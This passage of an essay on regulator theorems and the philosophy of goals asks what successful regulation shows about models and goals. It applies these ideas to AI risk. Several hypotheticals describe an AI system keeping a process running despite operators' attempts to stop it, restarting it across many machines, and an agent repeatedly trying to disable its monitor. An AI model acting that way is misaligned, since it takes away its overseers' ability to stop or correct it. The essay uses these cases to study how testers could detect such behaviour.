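In the comments on Harwood's essay, Richard Kennaway makes a different objection, that the theorem does not apply to any device that senses the variable it controls. The theorem assumes that the regulator senses S, but an ordinary room thermostat senses the temperature of the room, which is the outcome Z. Harwood replies that one can chain together copies of the set-up, one for each moment, so that the temperature at one moment becomes part of the state for the next. Kennaway rejects this because real feedback is a continuous loop. The chain seems legitimate as an approximation, but when the theorem is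 applied to a thermostat one step at a time, it shows only that the heating depends on the temperature the thermostat has just measured.

### Many later tasks

Wentworth also describes a situation in which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives data X, keeps a summary M of it, and later, before acting, receives more data Y that determines its task.

Suppose that the regulator reads a barometer in the evening and has to advise someone in the morning. If the only question is whether to carry an umbrella, and this is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 40 per cent, a one-bit note is enough. The regulator can store the same note after a reading that implies a 70 per cent chance as after one that implies 90 per cent. Now suppose that the person may ask about any bet on rain, at any odds. Some bets are worth taking only if the chance exceeds 80 per cent, so the two readings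 need different notes. Because any bet might come up, the note has to specify the exact probability of rain.

Suppose that whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one possible task has a different best action for each value. An optimal regulator must then store a different summary for each. If it must also store as little as possible, it will keep only these distinctions, so the summary M will be equivalent to P(S|X), the probabilities of the system's states given the data, up to a choice of encoding. This is much closer to the ordinary sense of "model", because the regulator has kept what its observations imply about the system in a form it can use later.

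Wentworth lists four conditions: optimal decisions, information that arrives in more than one round, a penalty for storing information, and a sufficiently varied set of later tasks. The storage penalty matters least here, because without it an optimal regulator might also keep useless details but would still have to keep the probabilities. Optimality matters more, because a regulator that was very good but not optimal could treat chances of 89 and 90 per cent alike and almost never do worse as a result.

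Whether a regulator needs a model depends most on how varied its tasks are. A thermostat always has the same task, so it doesn't need to keep information for other tasks. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, another essay on LessWrong, argues that a regulator has to model only what affects its score. For instance, an agent that always pursues the same reward can do well by learning how much reward to expect from each situation, without learning how the situations arise.

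### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham (1976) presented a more precise theorem from control engineering in *The internal model principle of control theory*. It is usually shortened to the claim that a feedback regulator must contain a model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory essay on LessWrong, says that in this sentence "every word needs a footnote".

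The standard example is a thermostat that keeps adding to its correction for as long as an error lasts. Engineers call this an integrator. Ignoring the time that the room takes to respond, let d be the disturbance, y the error and u the correction:

y(t) = d + u(t), and u(t+1) = u(t) − k·y(t).

With a disturbance of −10 degrees and k = 0.5, the errors in successive minutes are −10, −5, −2.5, −1.25 and so on towards zero, while the correction climbs towards 10. When the error is zero, the second rule reduces to u(t+1) = u(t). A constant disturbance follows the same rule, d(t+1) = d(t). In this sense the integrator contains a model of the disturbance, consisting only of the rule that the disturbance stays constant.

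If the night instead gets colder by 1 degree every minute, the same thermostat ends up permanently 2 degrees too cold. To remove this error, it would need a second integrator that stores the rate of change. To cancel a daily cycle of warmth and cold exactly, it would need an internal oscillator with a period of one day. The lecture notes *Output Regulation and Internal Model Principle* represent such a cycle with a pair of equations that fix its frequency but not its size or timing. The regulator can pick up the size and timing from the errors, but the frequency has to be built into its structure.

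*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* derives the principle for linear systems from a standard formula for long-run error. For a constant disturbance, the formula gives an error of d/(1 + K), as for the simple thermostat, but K now measures how strongly the whole loop responds to a constant error. With an integrator in the loop, a constant error would produce a correction that grows without limit, so K is infinite and the long-run error is zero.

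Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restates the argument using only sets and functions. The environment that generates the disturbances (the "exosystem") has states w, which change by a rule α. The regulator's internal states change by a rule β whenever the error is zero. Wonham makes four assumptions:

- The combined system settles, from any starting point, into a pattern that the exosystem determines.
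- Regulation is perfect, so the error is exactly zero once the system has settled.
- The regulator works by error feedback, so nothing outside drives it while the error is zero.
- The exosystem is detectable, which means roughly that differences between its states eventually show up in the regulator.

After the system has settled, each state w of the exosystem comes with a particular state γ(w) of the regulator. The regulator now receives no error signal, so it has to produce the right sequence of corrections by its own rule. This gives

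β(γ(w)) = γ(α(w)).

Running the regulator for one step therefore gives the same result as running the exosystem for one step and then taking the matching regulator state. By detectability, different exosystem states match different regulator states. The regulator thus contains a faithful copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

These assumptions exclude most everyday regulation. A proportional thermostat without an integrator can keep its error very small, but not at zero. Ruffini notes that thermostats that switch the heating on and off also fall short of the exact regulation the principle concerns, because the temperature keeps cycling around the set point. Perfect regulation is also possible with cause control alone, but Wonham rules out this case by requiring that regulation stay perfect when the system's parameters change slightly. A heater whose strength had to be exactly right would fail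 this test, and Wonham shows that regulators that pass it need both error feedback and an internal model.

The regulated system can also supply some of the dynamics that the regulator would otherwise need to contain. The derivation in *Some Remarks* assumes that the regulated system does not already share the dynamics of the signal. An electric motor that stays where it stops violates this assumption, so a proportional controller can bring it exactly to a fixed position without an integrator.

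The most important restriction for whether a regulator models people is that the exosystem runs by its own rule and does not react to the regulator. Operators trying to correct an AI system would usually notice that an attempt had failed and try something else. Even if they did not, the principle might establish very little about whether the system models them, because an integrator responds to a person leaning on a machine with constant force just as it would to a constant wind of the same force. Wonham writes that the principle represents only a "primitive" kind of intelligence, and he leaves learning and adaptation as open questions.

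### Every regulator has a model, and so does a doorstop

*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects the engineers' notion of a model with that of belief in cognitive science. Its version requires a controller that can fully observe the system it regulates. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem without that requirement, and it covers every regulator that meets their definition of "good".

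In Virgo and colleagues' set-up, an agent in state x takes an action, which changes the environment's state y and produces a sensor reading. The reading then changes the agent's state. They call a set of pairs (x, y) forward-closed if the agent and environment never leave it once inside. A non-empty forward-closed set that lies inside the good set is a regulating set, and an agent that has one is a good regulator.

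For example, a crude thermostat switches a heater on or off. The room warms by 1 degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. After each change, a sensor reads "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "middle" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. A "cold" reading turns the heater on, a "warm" reading turns it off, and a "middle" reading leaves it as it is. The good set contains every temperature from 19 to 21.

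| Now | Next temperature | Reading | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 19 | 20 | middle | on, 20 |
| on, 20 | 21 | warm | off, 21 |
| off, 21 | 20 | middle | off, 20 |
| off, 20 | 19 | cold | on, 19 |

Each of these four pairs leads to another of the four, so they form a regulating set. The next step is to read the table as a description of the thermostat's beliefs. For each state x of the agent, let

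ψ(x) = all the y for which (x, y) is in the regulating set.

In the belief map, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off.

Such beliefs count as consistent if they change as a careful reasoner's would. Someone who knew that the heater was on and the temperature was 19 or 20 could work out that it would next be 20 or 21. If the sensor then read "middle", the temperature would have to be 20. The heater would then stay on, and the belief that goes with "on" is again 19 or 20. This is less precise than the evidence allows, but it includes the true temperature. Under this definition, an agent may forget information but may not rule out a possibility that its evidence leaves open.

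Virgo and colleagues prove that a set of pairs is forward-closed if and only if its belief map, ψ, is consistent. The proof is short because both conditions require that if x and y are paired now, their successors are paired too. A second map, φ, gives for each x all the environment states y for which the pair (x, y) is in the good set. The regulating set lies inside the good set exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, which means the agent always "believes" it is succeeding. An agent is therefore a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs, not all of them empty, under which its task is always going well.

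The proof covers deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and otherwise assumes nothing beyond the definition of regulation. The theorem is this general because it allows trivial models, which Virgo and colleagues illustrate with a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief map assigns it the same set of environment states at every step. This is consistent, because a regulating set that contains the environment's current state will also contain its next one. The environment can be arbitrarily complicated and may include the people who use the door, in which case the doorstop has a model of them under the theorem.

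Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, who questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's beliefs change in detail with the evidence, and the detective acts on them. Many systems fall between the two, and the theorem alone does not determine where. The number of internal states limits how many different belief sets an agent can have, so an agent with two states can have at most two. The beliefs also depend partly on the observer, who chooses the good set and the regulating set.

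The theorem shows that any successful regulator can be described as having a model. That description fits a simple object such as a doorstop as well as a capable system, so the theorem does not support inferring a dangerous capacity from successful regulation.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini measures regulation by how simple it makes a system's output. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a record x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a constant temperature record, while an erratic record needs a long program. If a is the complexity of the record with the regulator on, and b is its complexity with the regulator off, the gap Δ = b − a measures how much the regulator has simplified the output.

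For Ruffini, a regulator R contains a model of the world W if the two share information:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R) > 0.

A description of both records together is shorter than two separate descriptions. Nobody can compute K exactly, but one can estimate the difference in length by running both records through the same file compressor. This gives a practical way to measure regulation without choosing a set point in advance.

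Ruffini then asks which pairs of world and regulator best explain the record x. Under a prior that favours short programs, the probability of a pair after seeing x is at most about 2^(a − K(W,R)). The world alone is enough to compute the record with the regulator off, so K(W) cannot be much smaller than b. From this Ruffini derives, for some constant C,

P(W,R | x) ≤ C · 2^M(W:R) · 2^(−Δ),

and concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world.

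The inequality holds, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A description of the pair cannot be much shorter than a description of the world alone, so K(W,R) cannot be much smaller than b either. Every pair therefore has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ), however much information W and R share. The probability is low because the world is complex, and a regulator gains no advantage by carrying more information about it.

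An off switch is a clear counterexample. Suppose a machine prints thousands of unpredictable digits by default, but prints zeros if it receives a stop signal. A regulator that always sends the signal creates an enormous gap between the output with and without it. This regulator is a single line of code, so it contains little information, and it cannot share more information with the machine than it contains. A large gap is therefore good evidence that something is regulating the output, but not that the regulator contains much of a model.

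### Recovering a model from many tasks

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that succeed by carrying out tasks on request, such as "reach this state, then that one", rather than by holding one variable steady. The paper calls these tasks goals, but they come from the person giving the instructions.

The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state, and every state is reachable from every other. A task's depth is the number of steps that the agent has to complete in order. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds at every task up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query such an agent can estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at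 most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two tasks and see which it attempts. Suppose a robot can force open a stiff door with an unknown probability. The tester asks it to try the door ten times and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times. The robot's first action commits it to one of the two. If the door opens 70 per cent of the time, a competent robot will choose "more than r" when r is 6, because that has a 65 per cent chance of success. When r is 7, it will switch to "at most r", which has a 62 per cent chance. The tester can infer from this switch, without seeing the door, that it opens about seven times in ten.

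For this door, a tester could infer the probability to within about 0.065 from an agent that performed perfectly on tasks of depth 100, or to within about 0.09 if the agent's failure rate were one half. With a perfect agent at depth 1,000, the tester could infer it to within about 0.02. A tester can therefore learn a great deal from success at long tasks, even if the agent often fails.

This is a much stronger notion of a model than Conant and Ashby's. The recovered probabilities describe how the environment behaves, and one could use them to simulate it. A constant policy would fail the test, since the agent has to change its choice as the tasks change.

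Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent is optimal at every task it can complete with its next action, its choices put no useful bound on any transition probability.

Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could handle longer tasks, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some tasks, so none met the theorem's condition. The average error in the recovered models still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest for agents that met it. This is encouraging for applying the result to real systems, which also fail at some tasks, but an environment with 20 states is much simpler than one that contains people.

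Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may now act at random, provided its failure rate is below one half, because an agent allowed to fail half the time could toss a coin between the two tasks and its choices would reveal nothing. It may also see only part of the environment. For agents that don't act at random and can see the whole environment, Cifuentes also shows that choices between just two sequences of steps are enough, and that the error then falls faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

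In the result for hidden environments, the agent can complete a task without being able to tell that it has done so, because the tasks refer to the environment's real states. If they referred only to what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes gives the extreme case of an agent that can observe nothing about the environment. The proof also relies on the agent having unlimited time, so once it has chosen between tasks, wandering at random is an optimal way to carry them out. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered.

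Richens and colleagues add that their theorem establishes only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it guarantees only that a perfect agent at depth 100 has an error of no more than about 0.0045, which is more than four times the probability itself. An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem's condition and still be badly wrong about rare events, including very important ones.

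The theorem also doesn't apply to regulation as such. It covers tasks that involve reaching states now, next or eventually. Regulation requires keeping a variable within an acceptable range at all times, and Richens and colleagues leave "always" out of the tasks they consider. More importantly, regulation is a single task, so a system may perform it perfectly for years without making any choices from which a tester could recover a model.

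### What a tester could conclude about an AI system

Suppose an AI system keeps a process running whatever its operators do. It might manage this because hundreds of machines run copies of the process and restart it automatically. Its behaviour would then not need to carry any information about the operators. A tester could check for this by asking whether some fixed behaviour would have had the same result. If none would, because every intervention needs its own response, then the responses must carry at least H(S) − H(Z) bits about the interventions. But the system could still be reacting to each intervention as it came, without predicting any.

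Success at a wide range of tasks would be better evidence. If the system could reliably complete many long tasks chosen by the tester, and those tasks depended on how the operators reacted, the theorem of Richens and colleagues would suggest that its behaviour encoded those reactions. The tester would not need to assume that the system wanted anything. The main gap is that the theorem requires fixed transition probabilities, but people learn and change their minds. The conclusion would be most secure for reactions that stayed much the same throughout the test.

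This kind of evidence is about the system's general competence, and the tester would have to collect it separately from any evidence of regulation. A system could also be dangerous without a model of its operators. The process that restarts itself on hundreds of machines would be just as hard to stop if the system had no such model.

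## Is the language of regulation free of goals?

A tester can find out whether an AI system keeps a process running against its operators' efforts without assuming that the system wants anything. But the founders of cybernetics would have denied that the resulting description is free of goals. One of the two stated aims of the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues was to stress the importance of the concept of purpose. In their view, scientists had discarded teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because its usual definition implied a cause that comes after its effect. They too rejected such causes, but they thought the concept was useful, so they redefined "teleological" to mean "controlled by negative feedback".

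The paper is inconsistent about what purpose is. It defines a purposeful act as one that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, which seems to make purpose depend on an interpreter, and it concedes that the definition is vague. Elsewhere it treats purpose as a physiological fact. In its account, people who decide to lift a glass of water select a purpose, and the muscle contractions follow automatically. It also describes some machines, such as a target-seeking torpedo, as intrinsically purposeful. It excludes guns because their owners can fire them at random.

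One can develop these remarks into three positions. The first is that regulation replaces goals, because once an observer has described what a system holds steady, and against which disturbances, mentioning goals adds nothing useful. The second is that having a goal consists in regulation. Yin takes this position on animals in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, where he describes them as collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. Similarly, *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* argues that one component of the old notion of a final cause breaks no rules of science, and connects it with the feedback loop. The third is that goals and regulation are both descriptions an observer chooses to apply.

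Whether we can argue about AI risk without attributing goals depends on how regulation relates to goals. If regulation replaces goals, we can. If regulation constitutes goals, showing that an AI system regulates something also shows that it has a goal, so the proposal is a way to test for goals rather than avoid them. If regulation and goals are both an observer's descriptions, a developer might hope to answer a warning by describing the system differently.

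### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor criticised the 1943 definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950), and some of his objections are about wording. The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change in an object's relation to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever other things move around it. The paper defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a "definite correlation" with something else. Taylor took this to mean only that the two stand in some mutual relation. On that reading, a car that runs out of petrol beside a tree seems to have attained a goal.

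A more serious objection is that a goal need not exist in the surroundings. Nahas (2025) recounts three examples in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on purpose in biology. King Arthur's knights looked for a Holy Grail that did not exist. A developing organism moves towards an adult form that does not exist yet. Even a torpedo is aimed at a ship's future destruction, not simply at the ship.

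Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same volume of *Philosophy of Science*. According to Nahas, they widened the class of purposeful things to include passive objects such as a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel. In 1943 they had used an ordinary roulette wheel as their example of a machine built to be purposeless. They also denied that a machine's purpose has to match its designer's. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their case of a weapon that, contrary to its designer's intentions, is organised to kill innocent victims. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes another of their examples, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if the driver were a set of sensors and mechanical controls instead of a human.

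They also complained that Taylor had not explained what he meant by purpose. Taylor admitted the omission and, in a rejoinder, explained purposeful behaviour by a desire for something and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. The belief can be tacit. If a chair collapses under a man, we can say he believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

Taylor's account does distinguish the two cars. A human driver who wants the man dead may get out and chase him up a flight of steps, or may stop if he recognises him as a friend. A car whose sensors steer by the man's outline will do neither. Attributing a desire and a belief to the driver lets us predict changes of method that we couldn't predict from the steering alone. But an onlooker has to infer the driver's desires from his behaviour, and with a machine there may be no other evidence. What the car will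 do next also matters more to the man on the road than whether it has a desire.

Both sides took feedback itself for granted. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that the critics had mainly attacked the black-box method of the 1943 paper and its use of the word "teleological", and that both camps accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. The black-box method and the definition by feedback do not fit together well. A black-box description covers only inputs and outputs. A thermostat with a gain of 9 and a heater that has no feedback, but senses the heat loss and makes up nine tenths of it, both obey the equation

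y = 0.1·d.

An observer who saw only the disturbance and the temperature could not tell which heater used feedback, and therefore which was "teleological" in the 1943 sense. They could still see that something was holding the temperature nearly steady. Regulation is therefore a safer concept than feedback for an argument based on behaviour.

### Goals that are absent or never reached

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler extended the objection about missing goals to cases without any conscious intention. Wright discusses Scheffler's examples in *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*. A standing passenger thrusts out a foot to keep his balance when a train lurches. A rat goes on pressing a lever after the psychologist has stopped supplying pellets. A baby cries for its mother, who has gone to the corner shop. The goal does not send signals that guide the behaviour in any of these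 cases.

The passenger is less of a problem for the concept of regulation than for the 1943 definition. He keeps the tilt of his body steady and senses it with his inner ear, so he needs no signal from the spot where his foot will land. His tilt is the regulated variable, and it exists whether or not any goal-object does. The rat and the baby are harder to explain as regulation, because what they do has stopped working.

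Around this time, several philosophers tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning a goal-object at all. Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel each produced a version. Tugby summarises their approach with two notions:

- Plasticity: the system reaches a certain outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- Persistence: when a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course for the outcome.

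A falcon hunting over a field has both. It heads for prey wherever it starts from, and it alters its flight if the prey runs or something gets in the way. Nagel's version applies more naturally to a heated house. Suppose the house starts the day within an acceptable temperature range. It is "directively organised" towards that range if, whenever a change in one variable would by itself take the house out of the range, another variable changes to compensate. For example, when more heat escapes, the furnace runs for longer.

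Sommerhoff and Nagel's account of goal-directed behaviour is almost exactly a description of regulation. Conant and Ashby took the outline of their formal definition of regulation from Sommerhoff, who was trying to explain in physical terms why living things seem purposeful. On Sommerhoff and Nagel's view, then, showing that a system regulates a variable shows that its behaviour is goal-directed. Anyone who claims that regulation is free of goals has to say what having a goal requires beyond regulating a variable.

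Both notions are easy to satisfy if nobody sets a minimum. Braithwaite required success under only two sets of conditions, so, as Wright points out, a dropped lump of clay would pass because it lands on the same spot in still air and in winds that cancel out. A ball released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that the compensation come from an independent mechanism, such as the governor on an engine. The ball does not count as a regulator either, because, like a tortoise's shell, it does not act against disturbances.

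Failed attempts are harder to describe as regulation. Wright repeats Scheffler's example of a dog that paws at a door to get out of a place it will never escape. Nagel's definition does not cover the dog, because it requires that the system actually stay on course for the outcome. The formal definition of a good regulator has the same gap. An AI agent that has tried many times to disable a monitor, and failed every time, has not held anything steady, so a warning based only on what the agent has kept constant would leave out these attempts.

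The obvious repair is to define a system's goal by what it would do if conditions were different. The dog, for example, would leave if the door opened. Tugby collects counterexamples to this repair, similar to those philosophers have found for defining fragility by what would happen if an object were struck. Suppose a cat is waiting at a mousehole to catch a mouse, but its owner would offer it salmon the moment one appeared. The cat would then abandon the mouse, even though catching it had been the goal. Or suppose a bird of prey always strikes slightly off target and only wounds its victims. It would behave in every situation as though its goal were to wound rather than kill. One could add the proviso that nothing gets in the way, but if an obstacle is anything that would prevent the outcome, the definition reduces to the tautology that the outcome would occur unless something prevented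 it. Tugby therefore takes seriously the idea that goal-directedness is a real property of systems, perhaps a kind of power, that no list of conditional statements can replace.

These examples count against a definition of goals, but a claim about regulation can be limited to stated conditions. Anyone protecting the bird's prey needs to know that the prey will be wounded, whatever the bird was trying to do. To study the agent that keeps failing to disable its monitor, a tester could weaken the monitor in a controlled setting and see whether the agent then succeeds. The tester would learn about regulation under weaker monitoring without having to decide what counts as an obstacle in general.

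Scheffler's other cat example is harder to dismiss. The cat's crouching would lead to a mouse if one came out of the hole, and to cream if someone put a bowl of it nearby. On Braithwaite's definition, the cat is crouching for both. But people say only that it is crouching to catch a mouse, and the definition doesn't explain why. Wright gives this failure so much weight because it threatens every analysis based on what a system would attain in various conditions. For someone concerned about risk, the practical problem is predicting behaviour, since watching the cat wait at the hole does not show whether it would follow the mouse into the next room or settle for the cream.

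Wright also argues more generally that a description in terms of goals conveys more than a list of events. "John went to the store to get some bread" conveys more than that he went to the store and got some bread. In Wright's view, the extra content is not a hidden causal law. A system might use a quantum device to choose its route at random and still reliably get round obstacles. Claims about regulation have much of this extra content too, so they are more than neutral records of events, even if they never use the word "goal". Saying that a thermostat regulates a room implies what would have happened on a colder night, but leaves open how the heat gets there.

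### Does a goal need an owner?

Nahas argues that goals have to belong to somebody. The argument draws on several European critics of cybernetics, among them the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published an attack on it in 1953. Jonas pointed out that when a pilot steers a ship, we attribute the purpose to the pilot, not to the pilot and ship as a single thing. If an automatic device replaces the pilot, the cybernetic account has to assign the purpose to the whole assembly of sensors, rudder and connections. Jonas replied that steering is only a means. If the pilot is following orders, the end is the commander's, and one can keep asking whose purpose the steering serves until one reaches a being with ends of its own. For Jonas, such beings are living things, which exist only by continually working to stay alive.

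Jonas also returned to the cerebellar patient whom Rosenblueth and colleagues had compared with a badly damped, oscillating machine. On Jonas's view, the comparison leaves out that the patient was trying to drink, which is why spilling the water counts as a failure.

Nahas generalises from these cases. A knife has a purpose only because someone made or uses it for one, whereas an organism has purposes of its own. Cybernetics tried to explain the purposes of organisms by comparing them with machines, but machines get their purposes from people, who already have purposes of their own. An account of purpose should therefore start with agents, which Nahas describes as systems that pursue a particular way of life.

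If this is correct, having a goal takes more than regulation, but the case for talking about regulation is stronger than before. A torpedo sinks ships even though its purpose may come entirely from the navy. The weapon that kills the wrong people is harder for Nahas to account for, because killing them is neither its designer's purpose nor, on this view, its own. Nahas would have to call its behaviour a malfunction, however accurately it tracked its victims. It can easily be described as a regulator, because it reduces its distance to a certain kind of person even when they move.

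Gilbert Simondon, another of the critics, holds that an organism keeps some variables steady as a means to something else, and gives up one steady state for another when it needs to develop. Nahas argues that Ashby missed this point when he compared an organism's essential variables with the dials that a ship's crew must keep within certain limits. Simondon's view is a problem for the regulation account because an observer could describe the old steady state perfectly and still have no warning of the change. Knowing what the stability was for might have helped the observer predict it.

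Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, accept persistence and plasticity as the marks of goal-directed behaviour, but argue that both come from an external field, by which they mean a large structure surrounding the thing it guides. A sea turtle returns to the beach where it hatched by tracking the earth's magnetic field, which redirects it wherever it wanders. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung away from the pile in straight lines. The beetles became disoriented when researchers fitted them with shields that hid the night sky.

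On this theory, behaviour can be goal-directed without anything having the goal, and goal-directedness comes in degrees, so even the ball in the bowl has a little. Babcock and McShea call the mechanisms inside the turtle or the beetle crucial, but insist that only the field directs the animal. The beetle experiment does not quite support that. It shows that the beetle gets its bearings from the sky, but animals with no interest in leaving the pile are under the same sky, so something in the beetle at least partly explains why it moves away. The theory is more convincing as a reminder that persistence can depend on surroundings that an observer might leave out of the description. The beetle stops moving in a straight line when the stars are hidden, though nothing inside it has changed.

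### The observer's good set

Jonas wanted to know whether the purpose belonged to the pilot, the ship or the two together. A formal version of this problem remains even when nobody mentions purpose. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, the definition of a good regulator treats the agent and its environment alike, except for a technical choice about the order of events within each step. Mathematically, one could call the room the agent and say that it regulates the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that this is odd and explain that calling one side the agent is a stance the observer takes.

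The observer also supplies the good set. Anyone can test how a thermostat and a room physically affect each other, but Virgo and colleagues argue that the good set is different because it describes what should happen. An engineer may take it from a robot's specification, and a biologist may use it as a convenient fiction that stands in for an animal's evolutionary history. Two observers can apply different good sets to the same system without disagreeing about what it does.

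This leaves a great deal of freedom in choosing the good set. The crude thermostat cycles through four combinations of heater state and temperature. If the temperature can be any whole number from 18 to 22 degrees, there are ten possible combinations. Once the thermostat is in its four, it never leaves them, so it is a good regulator for every good set that contains those four. Each of the other six can be included or left out, which gives 2⁶ = 64 such sets.

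Suppose that a system and its surroundings have a finite number of joint states and change by a fixed rule. Some state must eventually recur, and the same cycle then repeats forever. If an observer chooses exactly the states in that cycle as the good set, the system is a good regulator. So every object in such a world regulates something. Calling an AI system "a regulator" is therefore almost uninformative unless the good set is named, because only then can the claim be false.

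Conant and Ashby's other criterion, low entropy in the outcomes, does not require anyone to choose a set of good outcomes, but constancy at any value, even a lethal one, satisfies it. It also still depends on an observer to decide which outcomes count as different. If the observer sorts temperatures only into "survivable" and "not survivable", a room that drifts between 19 and 21 degrees has zero entropy, because all its temperatures fall in one category. A room stuck at 60 degrees also has zero entropy.

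Virgo and colleagues model their approach on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Taking the stance is optional, but it works only if the system's behaviour has the right patterns, and those patterns are real. In the formal theorem, the regulating set becomes the agent's beliefs and the good set becomes its wants. Nothing else is added to the wants, so at this level of description a goal and a good set are the same thing.

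In ordinary use, the intentional stance supports more predictions than a description of the outcome a system reliably reaches. Someone who assumes that a chess program wants to win and knows the rules can predict that it will usually take an undefended queen. Someone who knows only that the program reliably reaches checkmate can predict how the game will end, but not the moves. The extra predictions come from combining wants with beliefs and assuming that the program will choose sensible means, so they are misleading when it doesn't.

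Virgo and colleagues list three choices an observer has to make: where to draw the boundary of the agent, what to interpret it as trying to do, and how to interpret it as doing it. Whether something counts as an agent therefore depends on a frame of reference, somewhat as speed does. But some facts about it are the same in every frame. A passenger and a person on the platform measure different speeds for a train but agree on whether it hits another train. Similarly, observers may disagree about whether an AI system or its whole data centre is the regulator, but whether a process keeps running after its operators try to stop it does not depend on that choice.

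### What a claim about risk needs

In a warning about AI, the states in the "good set" need not be desirable or have anything to do with what the system wants. People can choose the set because they care about the outcome. Suppose they choose all the states in which a certain process is still running. The claim would then be that the process keeps running despite a stated range of attempts to stop it, and that it would have stopped if the system had done nothing. The observer chooses the variable but doesn't determine whether the claim is true, so a developer who preferred to describe the system as regulating its electricity use would not make the claim false. Intervening on the system can also help rule out some rival descriptions of what it holds steady.

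Such a claim does not refer to desires, beliefs or ownership, so the objections of Taylor and Nahas do not apply to it, even if they are right about purpose. Someone who agrees with Nagel will reply that it still attributes a goal. It does in Nagel's sense, but in that sense even a furnace has a goal, so conceding this does not weaken the claim. People who object to talk of goals in AI systems usually have a stronger sense in mind.

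The thin claim does not support predictions about behaviour outside its stated range. Suppose two systems have the same record of keeping a process running through fifty attempts to stop it. One runs a script that restarts the process whenever it stops. The other restarts the process because it is needed for an unfinished task. If the operators disconnect the machine, the second system might start the process somewhere else, which the script cannot do. Once the task is finished, the second system might let the process stop, while the script would keep restarting it.

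To choose between these predictions, a tester has to try the new situations or look inside the systems. Neither requires a theory of what the systems want, since a restart script could explain the behaviour as well as a desire could. Someone attributes a goal only if they infer, without further evidence, from "it has kept the process running" that "it will find new ways to keep the process running". That inference assumes the system will choose whatever means suit the end, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by having a goal.

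## How can one find out which variable a system is holding steady?

If an AI system has kept a process running through fifty attempts to stop it, the system is holding something steady, but that may not be the process itself. It could be the machine's workload, or progress on a task that needs the process. William Powers, a physicist who turned to psychology, developed the test for the controlled variable to choose between such candidates. The tester deliberately disturbs a variable and measures how much of the expected change the system cancels.

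Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, already mention a "test of significant variable". They compare it with Ashby's "primary operation", in which an experimenter puts a system into a chosen starting state, releases it and records what follows. Powers was more interested in where a system settles while a disturbance lasts. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, describes this with two equations, one for the system and one for its surroundings:

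output = f(input), and input = g(output) + h(disturbance).

The term h(disturbance) is the effect that the disturbance would have by itself. A tester who knows it can see how much of it the system's output has removed. The test has five steps:

1. Propose a variable that the system might be holding steady.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if the system did nothing.
3. Apply the disturbance and wait for the variable to settle.
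4. Compare the observed shift with the predicted one. If they are about equal, the system is not regulating this variable against this disturbance.
5. Check that the system senses the variable and acts on it, for example by blocking its sensor and then its means of action. The variable should move much further each time.

Suppose the predicted shift is 10 and the observed shift is 0.5. The system has cancelled 1 − 0.5/10, or 95 per cent, of the disturbance. In the thermostat equation y = d/(1 + K), 1 + K = 10/0.5 = 20, so K is 19. This is only an effective K, because a cause-controlled heater could give the same result without any feedback.

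The result depends as much on the prediction as on the measurement. If the room would in fact have cooled by only 2 degrees, the thermostat cancelled 75 per cent of the disturbance, and its effective K is 3. The tester can measure the unregulated shift in a room by unplugging the heater, but it is less clear what "doing nothing" means for an AI agent. The tester could take the agent out of its environment or replace it with a program that acts at random, and these might give different predictions, so the tester should report which comparison they used.

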